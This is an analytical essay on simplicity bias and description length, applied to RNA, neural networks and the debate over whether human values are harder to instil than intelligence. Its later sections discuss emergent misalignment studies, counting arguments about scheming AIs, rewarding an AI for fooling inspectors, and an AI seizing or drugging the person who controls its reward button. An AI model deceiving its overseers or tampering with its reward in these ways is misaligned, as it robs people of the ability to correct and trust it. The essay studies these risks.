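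Vergara-Browne and colleagues come closest to a comparison by testing two of their models at several stages of training. Before training, a model's parameters are random numbers, which a short program can generate from a seed. Such a model adds almost nothing to y, so a description that uses it is about as long as one that starts from nothing. Strong performance first came within reach after pre-training, but achieving it could still take programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers' further training, programs shorter by several orders of magnitude reached the same scores on the same tasks, because the models already contained more of what was needed.

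The length also varies from one pre-trained model to another. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models generally need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to perform equally well. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved at all. Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems, so some of what looks like rapid learning may already have been in y. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed smaller updates to get within 5 per cent of the performance of full training.

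Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge, and that training may change only its style, for example by making it write longer answers. They tested only mathematics, and warn that the results may not carry over to science or creative writing. A behaviour that the pre-trained model has no basis for could need a much longer update, even if it is simple to describe from scratch.

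## Whether real processes favour simple outcomes

Simple settings of the lock are easier to hit than complicated ones if random programs set the switches, but not if coin flips do. Most natural processes don't work exactly like either. RNA, for example, is a chemical relative of DNA, made of a chain of four kinds of letter that folds into a shape. Mutation changes the letters more or less at random, as coin flips would, but physical laws determine the shape that results, somewhat as a computer turns a program into an output.

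*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies which outputs a fixed rule of this kind, called a *map*, tends to produce from random inputs. A map can favour some outputs only if several inputs lead to the same one. With one coin per switch, each setting comes from exactly one series of tosses, so all settings are equally likely. RNA strands of 55 letters, however, have about 10³³ possible sequences (the inputs) but only about 10¹³ shapes (the outputs). Each shape has an average of 10²⁰ sequences, and some could have far more.

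### A ceiling on the probability of complicated outputs

A program given the map f and its input size n can run f on every input and compute P(x), the share of inputs that lead to each output x. It can then give more probable outputs shorter codewords, as in the proof of the coding theorem, and a codeword is enough to identify its output.

The codeword for x needs about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, and the instructions have a fixed length. So K(x|f,n) is at most −log₂ P(x) plus a constant c, which we can rearrange to give

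P(x) ≤ 2^(c − K(x|f,n)).

A complicated output therefore can't be common. This is one half of the coding theorem, and it doesn't need a universal computer.

Dingle and colleagues then make two approximations. If the map is simple, having access to it hardly shortens any description, so K(x) can replace K(x|f,n). Nobody can compute K(x), so they replace it with an estimate K̃(x) from a compression method that counts how many distinct patterns turn up as it reads through a string. The result is the *simplicity-bias bound*,

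P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on x.

For RNA strands of 55 letters, the estimated values are a = 0.32 and b = 3.2. A shape with an estimated complexity of 50 bits then has a probability of at most about 1 in 600,000, and a shape with 100 bits has a probability of at most about 1 in 39 billion.

The constant a also corrects for the crudeness of the compressor. If a program has the map, it can pick any one of the 10¹³ shapes with a 43-bit number, so no shape's shortest description can be much longer than that. The compressor's estimates go up to about 135 bits. Dingle and colleagues get a by dividing 43 by 135, so they don't have to fit it to the probabilities it is supposed to predict. They do use sampled data to set b.

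### Simple outputs that are rare

The bound sets only an upper limit on an output's probability. Hitting x therefore takes at least aK̃(x) + b bits of optimisation, so a complicated target is certain to be hard to hit, but a simple one may be just as hard. Under the universal distribution, a simple output's shortest program guarantees it a fairly high probability. An ordinary map might have no input that guarantees this, and it may be unable to produce some simple outputs at all.

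In *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) found simple but rare outputs in essentially every map they looked at. To see how much these outputs matter, they drew 10,000 pairs of outputs from each of four systems and predicted that the simpler output in each pair was more probable. Choosing at random would be right half the time.

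| System | Correct when random inputs generate the pair | Correct when every output is equally likely to be drawn |
|---|---|---|
| A computer with a small fixed memory | 79% | 63% |
| World Bank time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA shapes | 78% | 71% |
| Random polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

The values in the last column are probably too high in every row except the first, because only the first system was sampled thoroughly and the samples from the others likely miss many rare outputs.

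The guesses do better on outputs from random inputs because those outputs tend to lie close to the ceiling. By the proof about surplus, the chance that a random input gives an output at least m bits less probable than 2^(−K(x|f,n)) is at most 2⁻ᵐ. A huge number of simple outputs may be a thousand times less probable than that formula gives, but together they come up no more than once in a thousand tries on average. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* adds that the further an output lies below the ceiling, the simpler the inputs that produce it, and few inputs are simple.

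Rogero's claim holds better here than under fair coins, but only as a tendency. A simple target picked from a list of everything the map can produce may well be one that almost never occurs. Dingle and colleagues also point out that complicated outputs may still be more common *in total*, because there are so many of them. This agrees with Rogero's footnote about getting some complicated thing or other.

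### When the rule itself is complicated

The bound also requires a simple map. To test this, Dingle and colleagues built a map that takes a string of 32 bits as input and uses a 32 × 32 table whose entries were randomly 1 or −1. For each row of the table, the input bits are added or subtracted according to the row's entries, and the output bit is 1 if the total is zero or more. They ran a billion of the 4.3 billion possible inputs. The map strongly favoured some outputs, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs accounted for over half the inputs. But the favoured outputs were no simpler than the others.

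They then made 25,000 tables in which every row is the first row shifted along, so describing the first row describes the whole table. With these tables, the preference for simple outputs appeared only when the first row was very simple.

The original bound, with K(x|f,n), also holds for complicated maps. These maps favour outputs that are simple to describe given the map itself. For example, a machine that contains the text of *Hamlet* could print the play half the time.

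Whether a baseline favours simplicity therefore depends on the process. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, researchers expect simplicity bias in a wide class of maps but haven't yet determined which systems show it.

### RNA and proteins

Living things are a good place to look for the bias, because the laws that turn genes into molecules don't change with the length of the genes. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) explains why such laws might favour simple shapes. A shape made of repeated parts needs fewer instructions, which leaves more of the genome free to vary. Suppose one shape requires 20 specific letters in a strand of 100 and another requires 40. Then 4⁸⁰ sequences produce the first shape and 4⁶⁰ produce the second, so random mutation is about a trillion times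 more likely to produce the first.

Researchers compared random RNA with RNA from a database of natural molecules. For strands of 30 letters, the database had 40,554 sequences, which fold into 17,603 of about 3 million possible shapes. These natural shapes were mostly simple, and their frequencies had a correlation of 0.71 with those expected from random sequences. For strands of 100 letters, with shapes grouped into broad types, the correlation was 0.92, but it is based on 932 natural sequences and only 16 or 17 (the paper gives both numbers) types.

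A correlation of 0.71 leaves about half the variation unexplained. Some of that is noise, since there are only 2.3 natural sequences per shape on average. All the shapes are also computer predictions from the sequences. Even so, natural selection has acted on the molecules in the database and not on the random ones, so the match suggests that selection hasn't moved the frequencies of the shapes very far from what random mutation would produce.

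Proteins show a similar tendency. Many join into complexes, and Johnston and colleagues analysed about 34,000 of these, sorted into 120 bonding patterns. They measured a structure's complexity by the smallest number of different contact surfaces needed to assemble it. Among complexes with six parts, the most common bonding patterns needed few kinds of surface and were highly symmetric.

This doesn't show that simple protein complexes are more likely without optimisation, because symmetry might help a protein do its job. Dingle distinguishes "internal" explanations of simple forms, in which genes produce them easily, from "external" ones, in which a simple form best meets a simple requirement of the environment. If the explanation is external, the symmetry is a product of optimisation.

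Johnston and colleagues separated the two with a simulation. Each genome is a string of bits that describes a set of square tiles and which of their edges stick together. The tiles then assemble themselves into a flat shape. All genomes that produce a shape of exactly 16 tiles share the highest fitness. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, 17 look the same after a quarter turn, and these 17 made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the population.

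If all 16-tile shapes were equally likely, the 17 would be a 19.6-bit target. With the simulated process as the baseline, they are a 1.7-bit target. Selection can't explain the difference, because it did not favour any of these shapes over the others. Johnston and colleagues argue that the difference comes from the supply of mutations, since selection can act only on variants that have already appeared. They saw much the same relationship between frequency and complexity when they gave the shapes random fitness values.

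The relationship between frequency and complexity was also very similar in the simulated tiles and the real proteins. Johnston and colleagues attribute some of this agreement to chance, because the model is so crude. But the agreement makes an internal explanation of the proteins' symmetry considerably more plausible.

The bias towards simple outcomes also appears in a model of how yeast cells divide. Researchers varied the model's 156 adjustable chemical quantities at random five million times and recorded how the concentration of one molecule rises and falls. The curve for normal yeast was both the simplest and the most common they found.

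There is less evidence about whole bodies. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports simplicity bias in the biologist Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", stick figures that a computer draws from a few numerical genes. It warns that the bias will be harder to establish in real development, where researchers have much less data than for molecules. Johnston and colleagues also expect little bias in complex traits that depend on many genes.

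### Random neural networks

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, and its parameters determine what each unit does. Here the map runs from the parameters to the network's behaviour. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks small enough to measure this map. Each network takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a list of 128 answers fully describes a network's behaviour. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible behaviours, called *Boolean functions*.

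As Mingard and colleagues recount, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and two colleagues showed in 2018 that neural networks with random parameters compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones. This bias might explain the long-standing puzzle of why large networks usually do well on new examples, even though they have enough parameters to memorise their training examples and get everything else wrong. But nobody could easily weaken the bias to check that it was responsible.

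Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias towards simplicity in networks whose units use a function called tanh. They drew the random parameters from a wider range, which makes such networks more chaotic, and sampled a hundred million sets of parameters for each range.

With a narrow range, a function's probability roughly halves with each extra bit of complexity. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit, so the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to produce a function at one level of complexity as at another. A small change in the rate would upset this balance. If the probability fell by a factor of only 2⁰·⁹ per bit, functions with 120 bits of complexity would come up about a thousand times as often, in total, as functions with 20 bits.

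With the widest range, each of the simplest functions was still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. Each was therefore a 45-bit target, compared with 128 bits if all functions were equally likely. But complicated functions outnumber simple ones by so much that the network still nearly always produced a complicated one.

Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on the correct answers to 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 18 billion billion functions fit the training answers perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better on the test than tossing a coin. The strongly biased network made far fewer mistakes than the weakly biased one when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complicated.

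The two networks also learned different functions. In an experiment with 100 training answers and 10,000 samples, the functions learned by the strongly biased network all had an estimated complexity of about 70 bits or less, while those learned by the weakly biased network were all at about 70 bits or more. Both networks fitted the training answers, so the difference came from the functions each tended to produce in the first place.

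This is the best evidence that a process people actually use has a baseline like the universal distribution, because Mingard and colleagues changed the strength of the bias and observed the effect. However, widening the range of parameters may change other things about a network besides its bias. The researchers also trained larger networks on handwritten digits and small photographs. These too made more errors on new images as the range widened, but they were too big for the same direct calculations. The researchers think that much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from biases that training itself introduces.

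Networks can also learn complicated functions when the data require it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses experiments in which networks fitted randomly generated data almost perfectly. The networks still did well on natural data after the researchers switched off three standard techniques for discouraging complexity. So an inability to represent complicated functions doesn't explain the preference for simple ones, and those techniques don't fully explain it either.

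### Narrow and general misbehaviour

Tests on language models start from a different point, because the network has already learned a great deal. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model further on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Turner and colleagues then produced it with other narrow data, including risky financial advice.

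A model trained only on bad financial advice could become bad only at financial advice, or it could start to misbehave generally. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared these outcomes using measures of efficiency and stability, and showed that general misbehaviour is much easier to reach.

Description length is a possible explanation. "Give harmful advice" is shorter than "give harmful advice about money and good advice about everything else", because the narrow version has to specify where the harm stops. Both phrases are short only for a model that already has some representation of harmful advice, so the relevant quantity would be K(x|y), with the original model as y. But nobody has measured these lengths for the two outcomes, and easier training doesn't prove that a shorter description is the reason.

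Zhang and colleagues tested whether some patterns of raising and lowering the learning rate happen to produce the narrow outcome. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice several times, using different patterns. Among runs that learned the financial advice equally well, they found no meaningful difference in how the models behaved elsewhere, and the small gaps between runs shrank as they asked the models more questions. This fits Soligo and colleagues' result, but it covers only one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train directly for the narrow outcome.

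Another of their results suggests that broad misbehaviour comes partly from damage to earlier training. They trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The worst-rated answers caused broad misbehaviour, as expected, but the *best*-rated answers caused some too. A model can hardly learn to be harmful from good chemistry answers. It may instead be losing some of the good behaviour its developers trained into it, in which case general misbehaviour is partly what remains when that training weakens.

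Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, and says the question of why such narrow data has such broad effects "remains open". It also cites evidence that scores shift substantially when a different judge rates the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, the quick cure largely disappeared, and the models could get worse and better repeatedly. If a detail like length can change the result this much, the finding that general misbehaviour is easier is weak support for any rule about simple targets.

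### What counts as simple

The measurements on molecules and random networks depend on estimates of complexity, and the compressors used to make them miss patterns such as the digits of π. If a map often produced such outputs, they would seem to break the bound. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) notes that a map with simplicity bias can therefore appear to lack it. Dingle and colleagues exclude maps that produce many such outputs.

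This weakness can't explain the simple but rare outputs. A compressor that misses a pattern makes an output look too complicated, which would move it above the ceiling on a chart. The rare outputs lie far below that ceiling. Alaskandarani and Dingle also found simple but rare outputs when researchers had tried every possible input, so small samples can't explain them either. Other measures of complexity give similar results for RNA, tiles and networks. The compressor is a reasonable guide to large differences in complexity, but it is less reliable for small systems. For RNA of about ten letters, the bias Dingle and colleagues found was much less clear.

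How simple an outcome looks also depends on how researchers write it down. Mingard and colleagues list a network's 128 answers in a standard order, so a function that answers yes whenever the first input is on appears as 64 noes followed by 64 yeses. In a random order, the same answers would look patternless, although the network hasn't changed. The standard order is a reasonable choice, because describing a random one takes about 716 bits, far more than the 128 bits needed to list the answers. But the example shows that a network favours functions that are simple relative to how its inputs are arranged.

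The design of a network can rule out simple functions. Suppose a single unit multiplies two inputs, each 0 or 1, by the numbers v and w, adds a third number b, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. This unit can never learn to output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. That would require b to be at most zero, and v + b and w + b both to be above zero. Adding the last two inequalities shows that v + w + b is above −b, which is at least zero, so the unit also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. A network with one more layer can compute the function easily, even though the function's description is the same length for both networks.

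What counts as simple can also differ between a network and a person. Mingard and colleagues' image networks connect every pixel to every unit in the first layer, and their random starting parameters are drawn from the same distribution for every pixel. If someone scrambled the pixels of every handwritten digit in the same way, such a network would learn to classify the scrambled digits just as well as the normal ones, even though they would look like noise to a person.

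## Whether human values are a harder target than intelligence

Rogero applies his claim about complicated things to two properties of a mind, how smart it is and how good it is. The argument runs as follows:

1. The longer the shortest description of a specific thing, the more optimisation it takes to produce that thing.
2. The core of intelligence has a short description.
3. Human values have a long description.
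4. Therefore it takes more optimisation to make a mind good than to make it smart.

He uses "intelligence" to mean competence at steering the future towards some outcome. In its most general form, this means searching through possible actions and taking the one expected to do best by some standard. He describes his own values as a kludge of overlapping and often conflicting drives, and would be shocked if they fitted into a few pages.

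*Against Muddling Through* starts from the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a mind can pursue almost any goal. The thesis leaves open which goals are likely, and *Against Muddling Through* uses description length to help answer that. Description length is only part of the case, which puts more weight on how hard goodness is to achieve in practice. That is a separate claim, "Goodness is harder to achieve than competence".

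### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an older version of the argument. In its thought experiment, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, you are in a wheelchair, and you have a device called an Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The device can't take instructions in English, so you use a photo to identify your mother and set it to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes, which kills her and throws her body far from the centre, as you specified.

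You could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. You also care about her health and her state of mind, and would prefer that the family dog survive too. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality. He writes that a finite program could describe all the judgements you would make, but that the program wouldn't necessarily be small.

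A pump that resets until she is outside doesn't change the relative odds of the different ways she could get out. Suppose that without the pump, firefighters would bring her out alive one time in ten, she would die in a fall from a window one time in fifty, and an explosion would throw her out one time in 100,000. If you ask only that she ends up outside, she survives 83 per cent of the time, and the explosion happens about once in 12,000 wishes. That wish takes 3 bits of optimisation. If you ask for her to be a hundred metres away within a minute, and only an explosion can do that, the wish takes 17 bits and she always dies.

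So the harm from a badly worded wish depends on what the wording leaves out, how much optimisation the pump has to apply, and how likely each outcome was without the pump. If the firefighters had only one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, the mild wish would end in a fatal fall more than 99 per cent of the time.

Some readers later took the story as a prediction that machines would struggle to understand human values, and language models seemed to have refuted that prediction. Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 saying he had never argued this. The story is about how complicated human values are, and he thinks that matters for what we have to get a superintelligence to *want*. A system could predict every human judgement correctly and still not care about any of them.

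### Good, smart, or both

Every mind that is both good and smart is smart, so under any baseline, minds with both properties are at least as small a target as smart minds in general. This holds without any theory of complexity, but it doesn't show that goodness is the harder part.

Suppose one random mind in 2¹⁰⁰ is competent, and one competent mind in a thousand is also good. Competence is then a 100-bit target, and competence together with goodness is a 110-bit target. Good, competent minds are rarer, but nearly all the work goes into the competence. If only one competent mind in 2²⁰⁰ were good, most of the work would go into the goodness. The quantity in dispute is the number of extra bits,

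−log₂ P(good | competent).

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked in a published conversation (MIRI, 2014) how much optimisation power it takes to reach a friendly AI beyond what it takes to reach a generally intelligent one. He expected the answer to come from trying to build such systems, not "from a philosopher's chair".

Goodness without competence might be very easy, since a program that does nothing harms nobody. Rogero is interested in powerful minds, so his conclusion has to be about the extra bits of optimisation needed to make a competent mind good as well.

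### Aiming at a distant target

The philosopher William MacAskill objected to a similar argument in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The argument is that good goals make up a tiny part of the space of possible goals, so an AI will probably end up with a bad one. MacAskill replied that most of the directions in which he could fire a gun would miss the target, but this says little about his chances of hitting it when he aims. (He doesn't think the danger is negligible. He has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at roughly 1 to 10 per cent.)

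Rogero answered that if MacAskill fires a musket at a target beyond the Moon, he will miss however carefully he aims. On this view, description length can't predict which goals an AI will have, but it can rule some out and indicate how sophisticated a method one would need to produce a given goal on purpose.

The length of a description of human values does set a minimum on the work needed to hit them as a target, but that minimum is much lower for training than for blind search. Suppose the description takes a thousand pages, or about 6 million bits at 2 bits per character. A blind search would need around 2 to the power of 6 million tries. Training on people's comparisons between pairs of answers gets at most 1 bit from each comparison, so it would need at least 6 million comparisons if it had no other source of information. That is a lot, but ordinary text also contains a great deal of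 information about what people value, so training may need far fewer comparisons.

But a million comparisons are no use if they are about the wrong thing. Rogero's more serious objection is that AI companies have no training target that they know would produce the motive they want. He doesn't think human behaviour would work as a target, because it comes from a muddle of inconsistent drives, and a superintelligence would have to untangle those drives instead of imitating their effects.

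This objection also applies to simple goals. Suppose somebody wants an AI that fills warehouses with diamonds. A diamond can be described in one sentence, as carbon in a particular crystal lattice. But if inspectors reward the AI whenever they believe a warehouse is full of diamonds, the rewards fit "make diamonds" and "convince the inspectors" equally well. The developers don't know how to give the AI the first motive rather than the second, and this would be just as hard if diamonds took a thousand pages to describe.

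A commenter on Yudkowsky's note made a similar point about chance. Suppose nobody can influence an AI's goals, and the process that produces them favours goals with short descriptions. A particular 100-bit goal would turn up about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and a particular 1,000-bit goal about once in 10³⁰¹. Nobody would get either, so the complexity of human values hardly matters. It does matter if developers have partial control. If they can supply 500 bits of guidance, they can reach the 100-bit goal but are still 500 bits short of the 1,000-bit one. The commenter doubted that today's training works like this, because developers have little trouble getting networks to compute very complicated functions. But they may not know how to make such a function serve as the AI's values.

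### Counting possible minds

Arguments that infer what training will produce from the number of possible minds of each kind are called *counting arguments*. One of them concerns *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it waits for a chance to pursue its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the argument in a report on scheming. An AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training honestly, but a schemer can do well with almost any long-term goal, because it behaves well for strategic reasons. So there are "more" schemers, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

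Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody of the counting argument. Far more possible networks memorise their training examples than learn the real pattern in them, because a network that has only memorised can answer new examples in any way, not just the way the pattern requires. By the same logic, training should nearly always produce networks that only memorise, but in practice it doesn't.

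Their numerical example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each, so a full table of answers takes about 1.4 billion bits. The 992 sums supply about 14,000 of those bits. Of all the tables that match the 992 sums, the share that also gets at least half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to compute. The trained network nevertheless generalised to new sums.

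Networks can represent bad solutions, which fit the training data but fail on new examples. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on new examples. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing scores 50. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent, and the bad networks were usually close to it in parameter space.

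In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such reasoning to the creationist argument that a working protein couldn't have arisen because very few of the possible sequences work. The comparison is fair when someone treats all possible minds as equally likely, since neither evolution nor training picks uniformly at random from the possibilities.

But addition is poor evidence that training will also find complicated targets. The network filled in nearly 1.4 billion missing bits correctly because addition is a simple rule and networks tend towards simple rules. If the rule had had a thousand random exceptions, the network could not have learned the ones missing from its examples. Mingard and colleagues' small networks likewise did well on simple functions and badly on very complicated ones. The parody refutes a count that gives every function equal weight, but not a count weighted by simplicity.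 If human values are a list of unrelated exceptions, the addition network gives no reason for optimism about learning them.

Belrose and Pope also reject arguments from simplicity. They point out that "simple" may mean "short in a language that gives short codes to likely outcomes", in which case calling a goal simple only repeats that it is likely. They would rather start from biases that researchers have measured, such as a bias towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. They think this bias makes scheming less likely, because a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed.

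Their critics replied, among other things, that memorising was a problem until researchers found techniques to prevent it, and that nobody has yet found techniques to prevent scheming. This argument has some merit, but networks still do well without three of the standard techniques.

Another reply was that the choice of baseline hardly matters, since good goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities under any reasonable one. A well-known puzzle by Joseph Bertrand shows that the choice can matter, because "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the procedure. Suppose you draw a random straight line across a circle. The chance that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle is 1/3 if you pick the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you pick its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random.

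Those three answers don't differ by much, and the critics could accept disagreements of that size. The problem for the critics is that every baseline they consider leaves out specific information about people, while the actual procedure contains an enormous amount of it. One participant in the dispute drew an analogy with legs, which only a vanishing fraction of the possible genomes for animals cleverer than a mouse would produce, but which aren't hard for natural selection to produce. We can only find out whether training favours good goals, as life on land favours legs, by studying training.

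### A short definition and a long program

Rogero's definition of intelligence is short, but a program that followed it literally would be useless. An agent that can choose between 100 actions at each of 20 steps has 10⁴⁰ plans to consider, and it also needs some way to predict what each plan would lead to.

A mind that works at a reasonable speed needs a lot of knowledge in a form it can use quickly. Richard Ngo, who writes on the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of chemistry, which could in theory be derived from the basic laws of physics. Hardly anyone could work out the properties of a new material that way, so people and language models store huge numbers of facts that they could in principle rederive. Rogero acknowledges that real intelligence may need many parts, and mentions that human brains are among the most complex objects on the planet and that language models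 needed billions of parameters before they began to look smart.

His comparison therefore sets the *definition* of intelligence against the full *contents* of human values. Values also have short definitions, such as "whatever people would want if they knew more and had thought longer", and one could equally compare the contents of both. A mind that can practise medicine, write software and run a laboratory needs a vast store of facts and skills, and it is far from obvious that this takes fewer bits than a thorough account of what people care about. A commenter on Yudkowsky's note asked which was likely to need more complicated behaviour, respecting common-sense moral limits or inventing molecular nanotechnology. If inventing nanotechnology does, the complexity of values isn't what makes a powerful AI hard to get right.

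A good reply on Rogero's behalf is that a short learning program can pick up the facts and skills from the world, so the *conditional* description length of competence, given the world, could be small after all. But the same program can also learn what people care about, since people are part of the world.

The consequences of a false belief can correct it, but nothing similar corrects someone who wants the wrong thing. An engineer who wrongly believes that a bridge will hold finds out when it falls, and true beliefs about bridges are useful whatever the engineer wants. Rogero makes a similar argument when he calls competence an "attractor state" and says that kindness and humour are not. He isn't sure whether this or description length would matter more. A count of bits seems to me irrelevant to the attractor argument, which would hold even if values and competence had descriptions of the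 same length.

Comparing the two lengths also assumes that intelligence and values are separate parts of a mind. Belrose and Pope doubt this, and argue that training a whole network for its task generally works better than assembling it from a general-purpose planner and a replaceable goal. They see an AI's goals as a convenient summary of how it behaves.

They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for N plans for an operation, estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the safest. With a very large N, they expect it to pick plans that the estimator wrongly rates as safe, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating. They take this as evidence that a simple internal goal needn't lead to cunning plots. But the patient still goes untreated, which is a milder form of the Outcome Pump's failure. So an incomplete description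 of what people want is still a risk even if the AI has no separate internal goal.

### Pointing at values

If an AI already has a detailed model of people, a description of human values can refer to that model. Values might then need only a very short description given the model, even if describing them from scratch would take a long one. Similarly, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who owns Shakespeare's collected works needs only the title to find it.

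Matthew Barnett, a critic of MIRI's arguments, made a case of this kind in reply to Yudkowsky's note. He considered a function that reliably returns a number for how good any state of the world is, and that people can inspect and use in practice. With such a function, developers could specify a complicated goal without writing it all out. An AI would only have to care about maximising the function's output, and "this function" is easy to specify however complicated the function is. Barnett thought language models showed real progress towards one. His argument was about specifying human values, and he stressed that he had never accused MIRI of predicting that AIs wouldn't *understand* them.

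Yudkowsky replied that such a function wouldn't reduce the complexity of what has to end up inside the AI. He also denied that anyone could simply connect it to the AI, because the function has to exist as something physical, such as a person who presses a button when the results are good. An AI that investigates what controls the button may find that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control. He argued that judging an answer tends to be easier than producing one, and that developers can monitor an AI with the help of tools that have no goals of their own.

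Another commenter used a story about cultured meat to explain what Barnett's argument leaves out. Alice wants a cow cell that will grow into good meat in a vat, which she thinks requires about 500 specific gene variants. Bob points out that somebody has published a computer program that scores genomes for this, so the target can now be described briefly as "whatever scores highest on this program". Alice agrees, but the cells in her laboratory don't run the program. They mutate and divide as before, and she still has no way to put the 500 variants into them.

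A short description makes a target easier for a process to hit only if the process can use that description. K(x|y), the length of the shortest description of x given y, is small when y includes the scoring program, but the process that produces cells has no access to y.

Trained language models are a more hopeful case than Alice's cells, because further training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge. The tiny updates that Morris and colleagues and Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured support this. But those results are about what models do, and don't show what a model would pursue if it had more freedom than its developers have tested.

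Even if a model has a short pointer to human values, training may favour a shorter pointer to a different goal. Suppose that in the model's internal language it takes 40 bits to specify "what is good for these people" and 25 to specify "what these people will rate highly". If both goals fit all the training data and training halves a goal's probability for each extra bit, the second is about 33,000 times as likely. To rule it out, developers need examples where the two goals favour different answers and the raters know which is right, which excludes cases where the raters have been fooled.

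Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* would help with part of this. It holds that very different learners tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts, because the world makes some summaries much more useful than others. "Tree" is a plausible example, since it is useful to anyone trying to predict a forest. If "what people value" is such a concept, an AI will probably have it in much the same form as we do. But the hypothesis is only about which concepts a mind has. An AI could understand what people value without wanting to promote it, just as a zoologist can understand what parasites need without wanting to provide it.

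Long before language models, people disagreed about whether goodness could be added to a system that was already competent. In the conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky said he would be much gloomier about a friendly design that someone tried to add to a finished AI than about one included from the start. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt thought it was more a matter of degree, and that the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could apply it. A pre-trained model gives Steinhardt's approach one clear advantage because it already contains a great deal of information about people that later training can use.

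### How exact the target has to be

A target can be very complicated and still be large, like a random half of the lock's settings. So a full account of human values could be extremely long even if a wide range of approximations to it would be acceptable. Rogero calls the target tiny no matter whose values it represents, and expects the same of alternatives such as obedience or *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction. A long description isn't enough to show that these targets are tiny, because small errors would also have to be disastrous.

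Yudkowsky thinks human values are a harder target than intelligence. He has suggested that if you had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and altered it at random, the value of what an AI produced from it would fall rapidly. The difficulty of the target depends largely on how rapidly, because a target that tolerates more errors takes less optimisation to hit. On the lock with 10,000 switches, accepting mistakes in a tenth of the positions reduces the target from 10,000 bits to 5,300.

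The best argument for his view is that strong optimisation searches far beyond the cases people had in mind, and two standards that agree closely on ordinary outcomes may disagree completely about which outcome is best. For example, distance from a burning building is a reasonable guide to safety for the first fifty metres or so, but beyond that, moving further away adds little safety.

A natural response is to optimise less. *Soft optimisation*, which the AI researcher Jeremy Gillen has explored as a way to make the target for values bigger, covers methods that look for a good outcome but not the most extreme one. A simple version takes the top share q of the baseline, as ranked by an imperfect standard, and picks from it at random. Since this multiplies the probability of everything in the top share by 1/q, and removes everything else, any disaster D satisfies

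P(D after optimisation) ≤ P(D) ÷ q.

If a disaster has a baseline probability of one in a trillion and q is one in a million, its probability after optimisation is at most one in a million, however badly the standard misranks it. Best-of-N sampling has a similar guarantee, because the probability that N draws include a disaster is at most N times the probability that one draw does. Each bit of optimisation power can at most double the risk, and this limit doesn't require a complete description of human values.

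The guarantee needs a baseline in which disasters are already very rare, such as plans a careful person might propose. It also weakens as the task gets harder. If a useful result has a baseline probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰, then q has to be about that small, and the formula no longer limits the chance of a disaster with a baseline probability of one in a trillion.

Peter Barnett (not Matthew) and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, think the most valuable tasks are of this kind. Their example is automating large scientific projects. They argue that success at novel science depends on outcomes and requires overcoming new and varied obstacles, so an AI capable of it will be well described as acting to achieve goals. They expect such AIs, if built with current methods, to pursue unintended and catastrophic goals. If they are right,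 soft optimisation is safest for the tasks where it is least needed. But their argument is about how much optimisation the *task* requires, and it would apply to a short goal with a small error just as it does to a long one.

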